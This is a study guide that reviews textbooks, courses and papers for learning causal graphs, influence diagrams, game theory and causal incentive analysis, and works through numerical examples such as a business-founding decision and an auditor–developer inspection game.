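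These are reasons to return to the theory, but none of them requires finishing it first. Chapter 7 of Pearl's *Causality* makes far more sense to someone who has already seen a definition of an incentive and wants to know exactly what its subscripts mean. Chapter 3 can wait until the researcher has some logs and is concerned about a hidden common cause.

### Fluency tasks covered

The general texts prepare a reader well for the first two fluency tasks and partly for the third. The ratings below are judgements of how much usable practice each text provides.

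| Text | 1. Read independences | 2. Compute interventions and counterfactuals | 3. Turn a training setup into a CID |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Book of Why* | Explains the idea | Explains the idea | No |
| *Primer* (Pearl and colleagues) | Yes, with exercises | Yes, with exercises | Causal graphs only |
| Pearl's *Causality*, chapters 1, 3 and 7 | Yes, without exercises | Yes, without exercises | Causal graphs only |
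| Neal | Yes, with exercises | Interventions well, counterfactuals briefly | Causal graphs only |
| Peters and colleagues | Yes, more mathematical | Yes, more mathematical | Causal graphs only |
| Ness | Yes, in code | Yes, in code | Causal graphs, and some decisions |

For the third task, a reader of the *Primer* can turn a paragraph about a drug trial into a causal graph and justify its arrows, but hasn't yet learned to mark which node is the decision, what the agent observes and what earns reward. None of these texts covers the four incentive criteria or teaches how to solve a game. Ness's readers will have the Python skills the sixth task needs, but will have practised on libraries other than PyCID.

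## Koller and Friedman's Probabilistic Graphical Models

*Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Koller and Friedman, 2009) presents influence diagrams, which decision analysts were using by the 1980s, as an extension of Bayesian networks. These diagrams model an agent that makes the best decision it can with what it knows, which Pearl's books leave out. Readers can therefore learn both d-separation and how to model such an agent from one book.

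The relevant pages are hard to find. The book has 1,231 pages, of which the first three parts, on representing, querying and learning probability models, take up about 1,000. The fourth part covers both causality and decisions in about 120 pages. Simon Parsons, in *Book Review* (2011), thought that no earlier book on the subject could "hold a candle" to it, but he expected most newcomers to struggle to find what they needed. He didn't mind much, because at worst they would read more than necessary, but the extra reading is a real drawback for someone who wants to start analysing incentives soon.

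### The shortest route

Koller and Friedman's introduction includes a reader's guide that divides the book into units. The relevant units are the core material, Bayesian networks, causality and decision making, which total about 160 pages, not counting an optional section on learning causal models from data.

A machine learning researcher can cut this reading further. The core unit includes a review of probability and an introduction to undirected graphs, which incentive analysis doesn't use. The Bayesian network unit includes 28 pages on compact ways to write down conditional probabilities. Much of the chapter on utilities is about working out a person's preferences and attitude to risk, but in a training setup the reward code already specifies the utilities.

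The guide's decision unit also leaves out two sections that an incentive analyst should read, 23.3 on backward induction in influence diagrams and 23.7 on the value of information. With those restored, and going by the page numbers in Koller and Friedman's table of contents, the shortest sensible route is this:

| Sections | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 3.3 | 33 | Bayesian networks and d-separation |
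| 21.1 and 21.2 | 8 | Interventions and causal models |
| 22.1.1 | 3 | Maximising expected utility |
| 23.1 to 23.3 | 15 | Decision trees, influence diagrams, backward induction |
| 23.7 | 5 | Value of information |

These readings total 64 pages. Anyone who has worked through the *Primer* can skip the first two rows, which leaves 23 pages. Section 23.4 can wait because it builds on the inference algorithms of chapter 9. Until then, a reader can solve small diagrams with a table.

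Koller also teaches this material online in Coursera's *Probabilistic Graphical Models Specialization*, which consists of three courses listed at 67, 38 and 66 hours. Only the first, *Probabilistic Graphical Models 1*, covers decisions. Its outline lists decision making as one of seven modules, with three videos, two assignments and a programming assignment, and none of the module descriptions mentions causality. Taking the whole course for that one module would be a poor use of 67 hours, but the module is very good, and its slides contain the best short example of how to solve an influence diagram by hand.

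### Founding a business

Koller's *Maximum Expected Utility* uses the example of an entrepreneur deciding whether to found a company. The market is poor with probability 0.5, fair with probability 0.3 and good with probability 0.2. Founding the company yields −7 in a poor market, 5 in a fair one and 20 in a good one. Not founding it yields 0.

The diagram has a circle for the market, a square for the decision and a diamond for the payoff, with arrows from the first two to the third. No arrow runs from the market to the decision, so she has to choose without knowing the market. Founding is worth 0.5 × (−7) + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 2 on average. That is better than 0, so she founds the company.

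Suppose instead that she learns the state of the market before she decides. The diagram now has an arrow from the market to the decision. She stays out of a poor market, and her expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.5. Perfect information about the market is therefore worth 5.5 − 2 = 3.5.

In practice she might have only a survey, which comes out low, middling or high. In a poor market the probabilities of these results are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a fair market they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in a good market 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The new diagram has an arrow from the market to the survey and another from the survey to the decision. To solve it, multiply the probability of each combination of market and survey result by the payoff of founding, then add along each row:

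| Survey | Poor market | Fair market | Good market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −1.25 |
| Middling | −1.05 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| High | −0.35 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

The best policy is to found the company unless the survey result is low. This policy has an expected utility of 0 + 1.15 + 2.10 = 3.25, which is 1.25 more than the best policy without the survey.

The −1.25 total is already weighted by the 0.41 probability of a low survey, so her expected loss if she founds the company after one is 1.25 / 0.41, or about 3.05. The weighting doesn't change which action is best in a row, and it lets her add the rows directly.

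As a formula, with s for the survey result, a for the action and m for the market, the calculation is

$$\text{MEU} = \sum_s \max_a \sum_m P(m)\,P(s \mid m)\,U(m,a),$$

where MEU stands for maximum expected utility. The inner sum is over what she doesn't know when she decides, and the outer sum is over what she does know. The position of the maximum matters. Outside both sums it gives 2, the value of deciding with no information, and inside both it gives 5.5, the value of knowing everything.

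In the course's *PGM Programming Assignment*, learners implement this procedure in code, first computing the expected utility of a given policy and then finding the best policy. Trying every policy quickly becomes impractical, since a decision with d actions and m observed variables of n values each has d to the power nᵐ deterministic policies. The entrepreneur has only 2³ = 8 policies, but with three surveys instead of one she would have 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Choosing the better action in each row of the table would take only 27 comparisons.

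The rest of the assignment is about a heart disease that doctors find hard to diagnose. Learners decide whether to implant a defibrillator and work out the most they should pay for each of three imperfect tests. The code is in MATLAB's format, so a Python user will probably learn more by rewriting the founding example and checking that it gives 2, 3.25 and 5.5.

### Several decisions, and memory

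Backward induction extends the calculation to several decisions. Suppose the entrepreneur must first decide whether to buy the survey. She starts with the last decision, whether to found the company, which she has already solved. It is worth 3.25 with the survey and 2 without it. She then works back to the purchase. The survey adds 1.25, so she buys it at a price of 1 but not at 1.5.

This assumes that she still remembers the survey when she decides whether to found the company. Shachter calls this assumption "no forgetting" in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*. It means that an agent making a decision knows all of its earlier decisions and everything it observed before them. Analysts often leave out the implied arrows to keep the diagram tidy, so a reader has to know whether a missing arrow is implied or means that the agent lacks the information.

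What the entrepreneur remembers can change the value of her position. Suppose the diagram shows her reading the survey before she decides whether to register a company name, which costs nothing, and shows no arrow from the survey to the later founding decision. If she forgets nothing, her position is worth 3.25. If she forgets both the survey and the registration, it is worth 2. If she forgets the survey but can see whether she registered the name, she can still get 3.25 by registering it only after a middling or high survey, because she can later infer from the registration whether the survey was low. A researcher modelling an AI system with limited memory should therefore draw every information arrow and also ask which of its earlier actions the system can see.

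Shachter also warns that the arrows into a decision show only what the decision-maker observes before choosing, not everything the decision depends on. The payoffs affect whether the entrepreneur should found the company, but no arrow runs from them to the decision.

### When information is worthless

The value of information is the value of a diagram with an information arrow minus its value without that arrow. Koller states in *Value of Perfect Information* that, for a single agent, this difference is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when the policy that was best without the information is still best with it.

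The survey in the founding example would be worth nothing if founding in a poor market lost only 2 instead of 7 (an invented payoff). Founding without a survey would then be worth 4.5. After a low survey, the total for founding would be −0.60 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.25, which is still better than staying out. She would therefore found the company whatever the survey showed, even though it is just as accurate as before. Perfect information would be worth 1, because it would keep her out of poor markets.

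Both versions of the example have the same graph, so no graphical test can tell them apart.

Koller's slides also show that a close decision doesn't guarantee valuable information. Someone chooses between two companies, and each company's chance of getting funding depends on its condition. In one version the chances are 0.35 and 0.33, and learning the second company's condition before choosing raises the chance of success to 0.43. In another version the chances are even closer, at 0.788 and 0.779, but the same information adds only 0.026, because even a company in the worst condition has a 0.7 chance of funding. (A third version starts from 0.72 and 0.33. The slide gives 0.743 for the value with information, but its own figures give 0.738, so a learner who gets 0.738 has done nothing wrong.)

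### The statistical and causal readings

Not all the arrows in an influence diagram have to be causal. The entrepreneur's choice must have the effects the diagram shows, but the arrow between the market and the survey can point either way. With that arrow reversed, the survey comes out low, middling or high with probability 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24, and the market has a different distribution for each result. The reversal doesn't change the joint distribution, the best policy or its value of 3.25. Shachter calls this arc reversal. Analysts need it to turn a diagram like this into a decision tree, in which the entrepreneur must see the survey before she learns about the market.

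But suppose she could rig the survey so that it always comes out high. In the original diagram, this intervention cuts the arrow from the market to the survey. The market stays the same and the survey no longer gives her any information about it, so her position is worth 2, less than with an honest survey. In the reversed diagram, the survey has no incoming arrow to cut and the market still depends on it, so rigging the survey appears to raise the probability of a good market from 0.2 to 0.42 and the value of founding to 2.10 / 0.24 = 8.75.

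An analyst who mistook the reversed diagram for a causal one would therefore predict a strong incentive to rig the survey where there is none. (If investors also read the survey, the decision-maker might have a real incentive to rig it, but the diagram would then need a path from the survey through the investors to her payoff.) Incentive analysis needs a causal influence diagram (CID) because it is about what an agent would gain by influencing a variable, and merely statistical arrows don't show that. The value of observing the survey, however, is 1.25 in both diagrams.

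Shachter makes the same point with a fuel tank. A mission needs a full tank, and a gauge shows whether the tank is full. One graph has arrows from the tank to the gauge and to the mission. Another reverses the arrow between the tank and the gauge. The first is a fork and the second a chain, so observational data can't distinguish them, but only the second implies that moving the needle fills the tank. His definition of a causal network gives learners a check for each node. They imagine that the decision-maker could control it, remove the arrows pointing to it, make it a decision, and see whether the resulting diagram is still right.

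He also shows how to handle a variable that the decision itself affects. A patient choosing a treatment would like to know in advance whether she will recover, but an arrow from recovery to treatment would create a cycle. Shachter's solution, which he calls canonical form, separates the uncertainty from the effect. One node records how she would fare under each treatment, which is settled before she chooses, and recovery becomes a deterministic function of that node and her choice. Readers who know structural causal models (SCMs) will find this familiar, because the noise terms in an SCM play the same role as this first node.

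### Shorter routes to the same material

Shachter's chapter is 38 pages long in draft and assumes basic knowledge of decision analysis. It has no exercises or worked numerical examples, so it can't teach anyone to solve a diagram, but it explains what the arrows mean better than anything else of its length. It also draws a Markov decision process as an influence diagram, which gives reinforcement learning researchers a familiar place to start. To test for d-separation, it gives the Bayes-Ball algorithm, in which an imaginary ball travels through the graph and passes through, bounces off or stops at each node according to simple rules. Some readers will find this easier than checking every path.

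The chapter opens with a mistake in the model long accepted for bidding on contracts. Each company's bid is a separate estimate of the same unknown value, so winning suggests that the winner has overestimated it. The model implied instead that once a company knew its own bid, its competitors' bids gave it no further information about what the contract was worth. Drawing the graph makes the mistake plain. According to Shachter, it cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars in leases in the Gulf of Mexico before three analysts published a correction in 1971.

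Jensen and Nielsen's *Bayesian Networks and Decision Graphs* is the best choice for a reader who wants one textbook with exercises. At 447 pages, it is about a third as long as Koller and Friedman's book, and it devotes a larger share of its pages to decisions. A short route through it covers sections 2.1 and 2.2 on d-separation, 3.1 on building models, 9.1 to 9.4 on decision problems and influence diagrams, 10.1 on solving them, and 11.1 on the value of information. These sections total about 65 pages, or 45 without the material on Bayesian networks.

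Jensen and Nielsen's chapter on building models is particularly useful. It starts from short descriptions, such as testing milk for infection or telling a cold from angina, and turns them into graphs. This is close to the third fluency task, and most of the alternatives give little practice in it. The book also covers diagrams for agents with limited memory, but it is weak on causality, with only a page or so on interventions. *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2012) is a free survey that also introduces influence diagrams, and it may be enough for someone who doesn't need exercises.

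### A first text or a reference?

*Probabilistic Graphical Models* is a poor first text for this purpose. It is written for people who want to build and fit large probability models, so even on the short route a beginner has to keep deciding what to ignore. The *Primer* teaches d-separation with less machinery and covers counterfactuals at much greater length. A beginner can learn most of what they need about decisions from the founding example and Shachter's chapter in an afternoon or two.

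The book is an excellent reference. Section 3.3 covers the theory of d-separation and gives an algorithm for it, and chapter 23 brings together the general methods for influence diagrams with many decisions. Section 23.5.3 analyses when one decision rule has to take account of another, an idea that Koller and Milch had earlier applied to games with several agents. Researchers who write their own software for influence diagrams will probably need these sections. Each chapter ends with exercises, and the book's website has solutions to some of them, which helps people studying alone.

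### Fluency tasks covered

The ratings are judgements, as before.

| Text | 1. Read independences | 2. Compute interventions and counterfactuals | 3. Turn a training setup into a CID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and Friedman, short route | Yes, with exercises | Interventions only | Decision and utility nodes, but no training setups |
| Koller's decision module | No, but an earlier module does | No | Decision and utility nodes, but no training setups |
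| Jensen and Nielsen's textbook | Yes, with exercises | Interventions briefly | Good practice in drawing graphs from descriptions |
| Shachter | Yes, without exercises | Explains interventions, without numbers | Explains causal arrows and draws a Markov decision process |

For the fourth task, these texts teach how to calculate the value of information but do not cover the four incentive criteria. A reader who has solved the founding example will at least know what the first criterion is about, and can test a claim about a graph by assigning numbers to the graph.

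They also give a start on the fifth task, because backward induction works the same way in a game where players take turns and see each other's moves. But they don't include an opponent. In an example from Shachter, a clinic decides whether to offer a screening test and treats the patient's later choice of treatment as a chance node. This works as long as the clinic can assign probabilities to the patient's choice without first working out what she expects the clinic to do.

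## Game theory textbooks and the Cooperative AI course

Whether an AI developer follows the rules depends on how likely it thinks an inspection is, and an inspection is worth its cost to an auditor only if the developer might be cheating. A researcher has to solve for both choices to predict either one. The auditor therefore can't treat the developer's choice as a chance node, which is how Shachter's clinic treated its patient's choice.

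Textbooks teach the game theory in the fluency test, but they are long, and topics such as bargaining, auctions and coalitions don't help with the test. One small inspection game uses almost all of the material that is tested, so it is a good guide to which chapters to read.

### An inspection game

A developer has promised to follow a safety rule. It can comply or cheat, and an auditor can inspect or not. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell gives the developer's payoff, then the auditor's. The numbers are invented.

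| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Developer cheats | −3, −1 | 1, −4 |

An inspection costs the auditor 1 whatever it finds. Cheating that nobody detects costs the auditor 4.

The game has no equilibrium in which neither player randomises, because in every cell one player gains by switching. If the developer complies, the auditor would rather not inspect, and if the auditor doesn't inspect, the developer would rather cheat. If the developer cheats, the auditor would rather inspect, and if the auditor inspects, the developer would rather comply.

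The players must therefore randomise, and a player will do that only if both actions give it the same expected payoff. Let p be the probability of cheating and q the probability of an inspection. The developer gets 0 by complying and −3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 4q by cheating, so it is indifferent when q = 1/4. The auditor gets −1 by inspecting and −4p by not inspecting, so it is indifferent when p = 1/4. In equilibrium, cheating and inspection each have a probability of 1/4, and the expected payoffs are 0 for the developer and −1 for the auditor.

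Beginners often find it odd that each player's probability depends only on the other's payoffs. If a regulator raises the penalty for cheating from 3 to 9, the auditor inspects only one time in ten, but the developer still cheats a quarter of the time and the auditor still gets −1. Lowering the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.4, however, would reduce cheating to one time in ten.

The equilibrium is a poor result for the auditor, who could also get −1 by always inspecting, whatever the developer does. The auditor does much better if it can commit in advance to an inspection rate that the developer knows. At a rate of 26%, cheating is worth 1 − 4 × 0.26 = −0.04 to the developer, so it complies, and the auditor loses only 0.26. That loss approaches 0.25 as the rate falls towards 25%. The auditor inspects about as often as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the developer no longer cheats.

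Backward induction gives the same answer. The developer moves last and complies if the rate is above a quarter. Below a quarter it cheats, and the auditor loses q + 4(1 − q), which is more than 3.25. The auditor therefore chooses the lowest rate that secures compliance. (At exactly a quarter the developer is indifferent. In the subgame perfect equilibrium it complies there, because otherwise the auditor could always gain by moving slightly closer to a quarter and would have no best rate.)

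The developer has to know the inspection rate without seeing each decision to inspect. If it could see those decisions, it would cheat whenever no inspection was coming, and the auditor could do no better than to inspect every time and get a payoff of −1. In a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), the original game has two decision nodes with no arrow between them. The version with commitment has a decision node for the rate, with arrows to the developer's decision and to a chance node for the inspection. No arrow runs from that chance node to the developer's decision.

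Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed an inspector who can announce a randomised policy in advance. The survey *Inspection Games* traces the study of inspection games to arms control problems in the 1960s and treats this kind of advance announcement, called leadership, as one of the field's important concepts.

The announcement is hard to make believable because, once the developer complies, each inspection uses resources without catching a violation, and the auditor is tempted to skip it. *Commitment versus Flexibility* suggests that an enforcement authority could commit itself through contracts with its employees, though it might not be able to make those contracts depend on how much cheating occurs. An auditor of AI developers might be able to commit itself by picking its targets through a public lottery.

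Commitment helps because the players' interests partly overlap. Both prefer compliance without an inspection to cheating with an inspection. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player gains nothing by announcing the equilibrium mixed strategy.

### Choosing a textbook

The best first text is probably Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Essentials of Game Theory* (2008), an 88-page crash course. In *Book announcements*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2008) called it the booklet they wished they'd had when they were starting out. A safety researcher needs chapters 1, 2 and 4 first, on simultaneous games, equilibrium and games with sequential moves. Chapter 5, on players who can't see everything that has happened, and chapter 7, on uncertainty about payoffs, should come soon after. Chapters 3 and 6 can wait, and chapter 8, on coalitions, isn't needed for the fluency test. The book's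 main weakness is a lack of practice, since the table of contents lists no exercises.

*Essentials* is drawn from a much longer book by the same authors, *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2008). Chapters 3 to 6 of the longer book cover most of the same game theory, with proofs of key results and methods of computation. Chapter 6 also introduces compact ways to write down games, including MAIDs. Other chapters cover subjects such as voting, auctions and logics of knowledge. Shoham and Leyton-Brown offer a free manuscript of the longer book for reading on screen, so readers can get the core material without buying *Essentials*. Its page numbers differ from the printed book's, so section numbers are safer to follow.

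Osborne and Rubinstein's *A course in game theory* (1994) is more demanding. It gives precise definitions and full proofs, and emphasises what the basic concepts mean. The most useful parts for a safety researcher are sections 2.1 to 2.3 on Nash equilibrium, 2.6 on private information, 3.1 on randomised policies, and 6.1 and 6.2 on subgame perfect equilibrium. These sections total only 31 pages, but most readers will need to read them slowly.

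Section 3.2 is also worth reading for its discussion of what a randomised equilibrium means. A company probably doesn't decide at random whether to cheat. The probability of one quarter in the inspection game makes more sense as the share of developers who cheat in a large group, or as the auditor's uncertainty about one of them. An AI system that samples its actions, however, can literally randomise.

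Osborne and Rubinstein provide their full text and a solution manual free online. The manual makes their book the best of these for someone studying alone who wants exercises. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a free chapter from Osborne's introductory textbook, is an easier source of worked examples. It applies the method of the inspection game to experts who may recommend unnecessary repairs and to witnesses deciding whether to report a crime.

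Fudenberg and Tirole's *Game Theory* (1991) is an advanced text that concentrates on the topics most useful in economics. Its fourteen chapters cover simultaneous games, then games that unfold over time, then both again with private information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* (2016), a graduate course, assigned the book's first two chapters alongside research papers on the foundations of equilibrium. The book's 608 pages make it a poor place to start, but a researcher might return to it for situations in which a player's moves gradually reveal private information, such as when an overseer tries to learn a system's goals from its behaviour.

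Machine learning researchers will probably find *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) the most familiar textbook. Chapter 3 has a dictionary that translates reinforcement learning terms into game theory terms. Readers analysing incentives also need chapter 4, which explains equilibrium, although the preface suggests that those who know deep reinforcement learning and want to build agents quickly can go from chapter 3 straight to chapter 9. Chapters 3 and 4 total about 45 pages, and most of the second half, on deep learning, can wait.

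The table of contents lists nothing on game trees, subgame perfect equilibrium or games with private information, so the book can't be a researcher's only source. But chapters 5 and 6 cover what happens when the players are learning algorithms, which the other books treat much more briefly or not at all.

In the inspection game, the developer's expected payoff is p(1 − 4q), so its gradient with respect to p is 1 − 4q. The auditor's gradient with respect to q is 4p − 1. If both players follow these gradients in very small steps, starting near the equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4), the two probabilities circle that point and never settle there. When inspections are rare, cheating rises, which makes inspections rise, which makes cheating fall, and then inspections fall again. So a researcher who has computed an equilibrium still has to check whether training would reach it.

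The table compares the books on the features that matter most to someone choosing one.

| Book | Pages | Proofs | Exercises | Price | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Essentials* | 88 | Left to the longer book | None listed | $50 in hardback | Anyone with a professional need for the basics |
| *Multiagent Systems* | 533 | Key results | None listed | $85, manuscript free | Advanced undergraduates and graduates |
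| Osborne and Rubinstein | 352 | Full | Over 100, with solutions | Free online | Advanced undergraduates and graduates |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | 608 | Yes | Yes | $105 list price | Advanced students, mainly of economics |
| Albrecht and colleagues | About 370 | Some | On GitHub, with Python code | Free online | Readers with undergraduate mathematics |

### The online course

*Game Theory*, a lecture course by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, has run for years on Coursera, where more than 580,000 people have enrolled. Its syllabus closely follows *Essentials*, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham wrote. Coursera lists 52 videos and 15 assignments and estimates that they take about 20 hours.

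Weeks 1, 2, 4 and 6, on basic definitions, randomised policies, sequential games and private information, have 34 of those videos. If the other weeks take as long per video, this part of the course takes about 13 hours. The follow-up course, *Game Theory II*, covers voting, auctions and the design of rules, so it can wait.

The assignments are the main reason to choose the course over the book. The course requires basic probability and comfort with rigorous arguments, and some light calculus helps. The intended reader has all of these. One reviewer with university degrees but no mathematics found the lectures very hard to follow. *Game Theory* averages 3.6 from 35 reviews on Class Central and 4.6 from about 4,800 on Coursera. The lectures are free on YouTube.

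### Where to find each step

The steps of the inspection game appear in these places:

| Step | *Essentials* | *Multiagent Systems* | Osborne and Rubinstein | Albrecht and colleagues | Online course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each cell for an equilibrium | Chapters 1 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.3 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 3.1, 4.2 and 4.4 | Week 1 |
| Find the probabilities that leave each player indifferent | Chapter 2 | 3.3.3 | 3.1 | Definition only, in 4.4 | Week 2 |
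| Work out what the auditor can guarantee | Chapter 3 | 3.4.1 | 2.5, for games of pure conflict | 4.3, for games of pure conflict | Week 3 |
| Let one player move first and solve backwards | Chapter 4 | 5.1.3 and 5.1.4 | 6.1 and 6.2 | No | Week 4 |
| Add private information | Chapter 7 | 6.3 | 2.6 | No | Week 6 |

A learner has to adapt the fourth step to handle the auditor's commitment. Most introductory game trees have a few branches at each node, but the auditor can choose any rate between 0 and 1. The reasoning stays the same, but the learner must first work out which reply each range of rates leads to.

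### The Cooperative AI Foundation's course

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* is an eight-week online course that takes 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion led by someone who works in the field. Its most recent listed run was from 6 July to 28 August 2026.

The Cooperative AI course covers eight topics: what cooperative AI is, game theory and mixed-motive settings, large and complex systems of agents, cooperative agents, infrastructure for cooperation, AI for human cooperation, ways the work could backfire, and how to set priorities. The organisers expect little prior knowledge beyond some experience of beneficial AI and the ability to read academic papers. Past participants have included a freelance journalist and a computer science lecturer.

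In *How to Engage with the Curriculum*, the foundation says each of the eight sections should take three to four hours. Reading the curriculum alone would therefore take 24 to 32 hours, compared with 36 to 44 for the course with its discussions. Most of the required material has no prerequisites, but most of the optional material does. The foundation says the curriculum is still in beta, so its contents may change.

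The second section, *Mixed Motive Settings*, is the closest to a game theory lesson. It distinguishes fully cooperative settings, where the agents share all their objectives, from fully competitive ones, where what is good for one agent is bad for the others. Mixed-motive settings, such as the inspection game, fall in between. The foundation concentrates on these because most real interactions are mixed-motive, and because companies already have commercial reasons to make agents with the same goals work well together.

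The required work takes about two hours, including 75 minutes of exercises. Learners list four settings of each kind, look for one that fits none of the kinds, and place six examples on a scale from cooperative to competitive, including warehouse robots and people fishing from the same lake. They also read Anthropic's account of having its Claude model run a small shop, and consider how the model might behave if its developers trained it to run the shop better. None of the exercises involves calculating an equilibrium, but they teach learners to recognise when a problem involves strategic behaviour, which textbooks rarely teach.

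In another of the six examples, two friends want to meet in town but can't communicate, and each slightly prefers a different place. Students using the curriculum only have to judge how cooperative this situation is. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Computing Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, solve a game with the same structure, in which each player gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they fail to meet. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. In the third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the other's favourite. A researcher who wants to know whether two AI agents will coordinate needs this calculation as well as the classification.

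The most useful exercise for the fluency test is an optional one that gives learners 30 minutes to write one of the example settings as a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several players, and to consider how to represent differences in what the agents know. This is close to the third fluency task because learners turn a description into a formal model.

### Selected sections or a whole book?

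The curriculum has an *Appendix* for people who lack the background for some of its material. The part headed "Intermediate Game Theory" picks sections from *Multiagent Systems*, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and a paper on regret, and gives a word count for each:

| Subject | Source | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous games | *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, chapter 3 up to 3.2 | 1,800 |
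| Games with sequential moves | *Multiagent Systems*, 5.1 up to 5.1.2 | 1,500 |
| Repeated games | *Multiagent Systems*, 6.1 without 6.1.3 | 2,300 |
| Equilibrium | *Multiagent Systems*, 3.3 up to 3.3.2 | 1,400 |
| Equilibrium | *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, chapter 4 up to 4.2, and 4.4 | 2,900 |
| Markov games | *Multiagent Systems*, 6.2 without 6.2.3 | 1,100 |
| Markov games | *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 3.3 and 3.4 | 3,000 |
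| Regret | *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, section 2 | 3,800 |

The readings total 17,800 words and come with a 12-minute video. At 100 words a minute, a plausible pace for technical prose, the reading takes about three hours. Someone who took twice as long would still finish well before a student of the online course.

The fluency test requires even less, only the rows on simultaneous games, sequential games and equilibrium, which total 7,600 words. Regret takes up more than a fifth of the reading, but none of the six tasks uses it. A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned so far by always taking that action. If our developer complies through four rounds without an inspection, its regret for cheating is 4. If it cheats in the fifth round and the auditor catches it, its regret for complying is 3. An algorithm called regret matching chooses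 actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so the developer would next cheat with probability 4/7. This is useful for people who train agents to play games, but an incentive analyst can leave it for later.

The list is also poorly ordered for studying from start to finish. The selections on sequential and repeated games rely on the idea of equilibrium but come before the selections on it. The equilibrium sections would be better read second.

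The more serious problem is that the selections stop too early. In *Multiagent Systems*, the equilibrium selection ends just before section 3.3.3, "Finding Nash equilibria", and the selection on sequential games ends just before subgame perfect equilibrium and backward induction. A reader who follows the appendix exactly will know what an equilibrium is, but may not be able to find the probabilities in the inspection game and won't learn from the appendix how to rule out a non-credible threat. The omissions are easy to fix, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown cover subgame perfect equilibrium and backward induction in about nine pages of the free manuscript.

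Readers can skip proofs at first with little loss, since no fluency task requires one. But proofs show which assumptions a result depends on. For example, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and actions, but only if the players can randomise. Without randomisation, the inspection game has no equilibrium. A researcher who wants to prove new results about games on graphs will eventually need the proofs.

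The appendix also omits games with private information, which is a bigger gap because many safety problems take that form. For example, the auditor might face two types of developer. Scrupulous ones would lose by cheating even if nobody checked, and tempted ones have the payoffs in the original game. Each developer knows its own type, but the auditor can't tell them apart.

If half the developers are tempted to cheat, the overall rate of cheating must still be a quarter for the auditor to be indifferent, so each tempted developer cheats half the time. If only one in five is tempted, the auditor loses at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 by never inspecting. This is less than the cost of an inspection, so it never inspects and every tempted developer cheats. But an auditor that could commit to inspecting just over a quarter of the time would make them all comply and lose only about 0.25.

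The solution, called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, gives a policy for each type of developer. In a MAID, the type is a chance node with an arrow to the developer's decision and none to the auditor's. An overseer who doesn't know whether a model has the goals its developers intended is in much the same position as this auditor, so private information is worth the extra hour or two it takes to include.

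The largest loss is probably practice, since the game theory part of the appendix has readings and a video but no problems to solve. The indifference calculation is easy to follow on the page, but many people who have followed it will use the wrong player's payoffs when they first try it themselves. The assignments from the online course or some of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises are worth adding.

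A machine learning researcher can probably learn enough game theory fastest by reading chapters 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 of *Essentials* (or the same material in the free manuscript) and doing the assignments for weeks 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the online course. The appendix is more useful for someone who already knows some game theory but needs to learn one concept, such as Markov games, before reading a particular paper.

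### Fluency tasks covered

All of these resources bear mainly on the fifth task, which has three parts. The ratings are again judgements.

| Resource | Solve for Nash equilibria | Solve for subgame perfect equilibria | Draw the game as a MAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Essentials* | Yes, without exercises | Yes, without exercises | No |
| *Multiagent Systems* | Yes, with algorithms | Yes, with algorithms | Brief introduction |
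| Osborne and Rubinstein | Yes, with exercises and solutions | Yes, with exercises and solutions | No |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | Yes, with exercises | Yes, with exercises | No |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Explains the idea and how agents might learn one | No | No |
| Online course | Yes, with assignments | Yes, with assignments | No |
| Cooperative AI course | Teaches learners to classify games | No | No |
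| Its game theory appendix | Explains the idea | No | No |

For the third task, the Cooperative AI course gives some practice in turning a described setting into a formal model, though it uses Markov games rather than causal influence diagrams (CIDs). Albrecht and colleagues' code is good preparation for the sixth task, but it trains agents rather than analysing diagrams. Learners still need other sources for d-separation, interventions, counterfactuals and the four incentive criteria.

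## Tutorials and papers on incentives in causal influence diagrams

The four incentive criteria come from the Causal Incentives Working Group and aren't in any of the textbooks in the previous sections. The best single source for them is *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper behind the recommender example, which is nine pages long plus appendices of proofs. Everitt and colleagues define four incentives for a system that makes one decision, prove a graphical test for each, and apply the tests to two examples. The one-decision setting includes supervised learning, bandit problems and the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process.

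On the Causal Incentives website, the group marks two earlier papers, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, as superseded by this one. Learners can skip both. Some terms have changed since those papers. Value of information was called an "observation incentive", value of control an "intervention incentive", and an instrumental control incentive a "control incentive".

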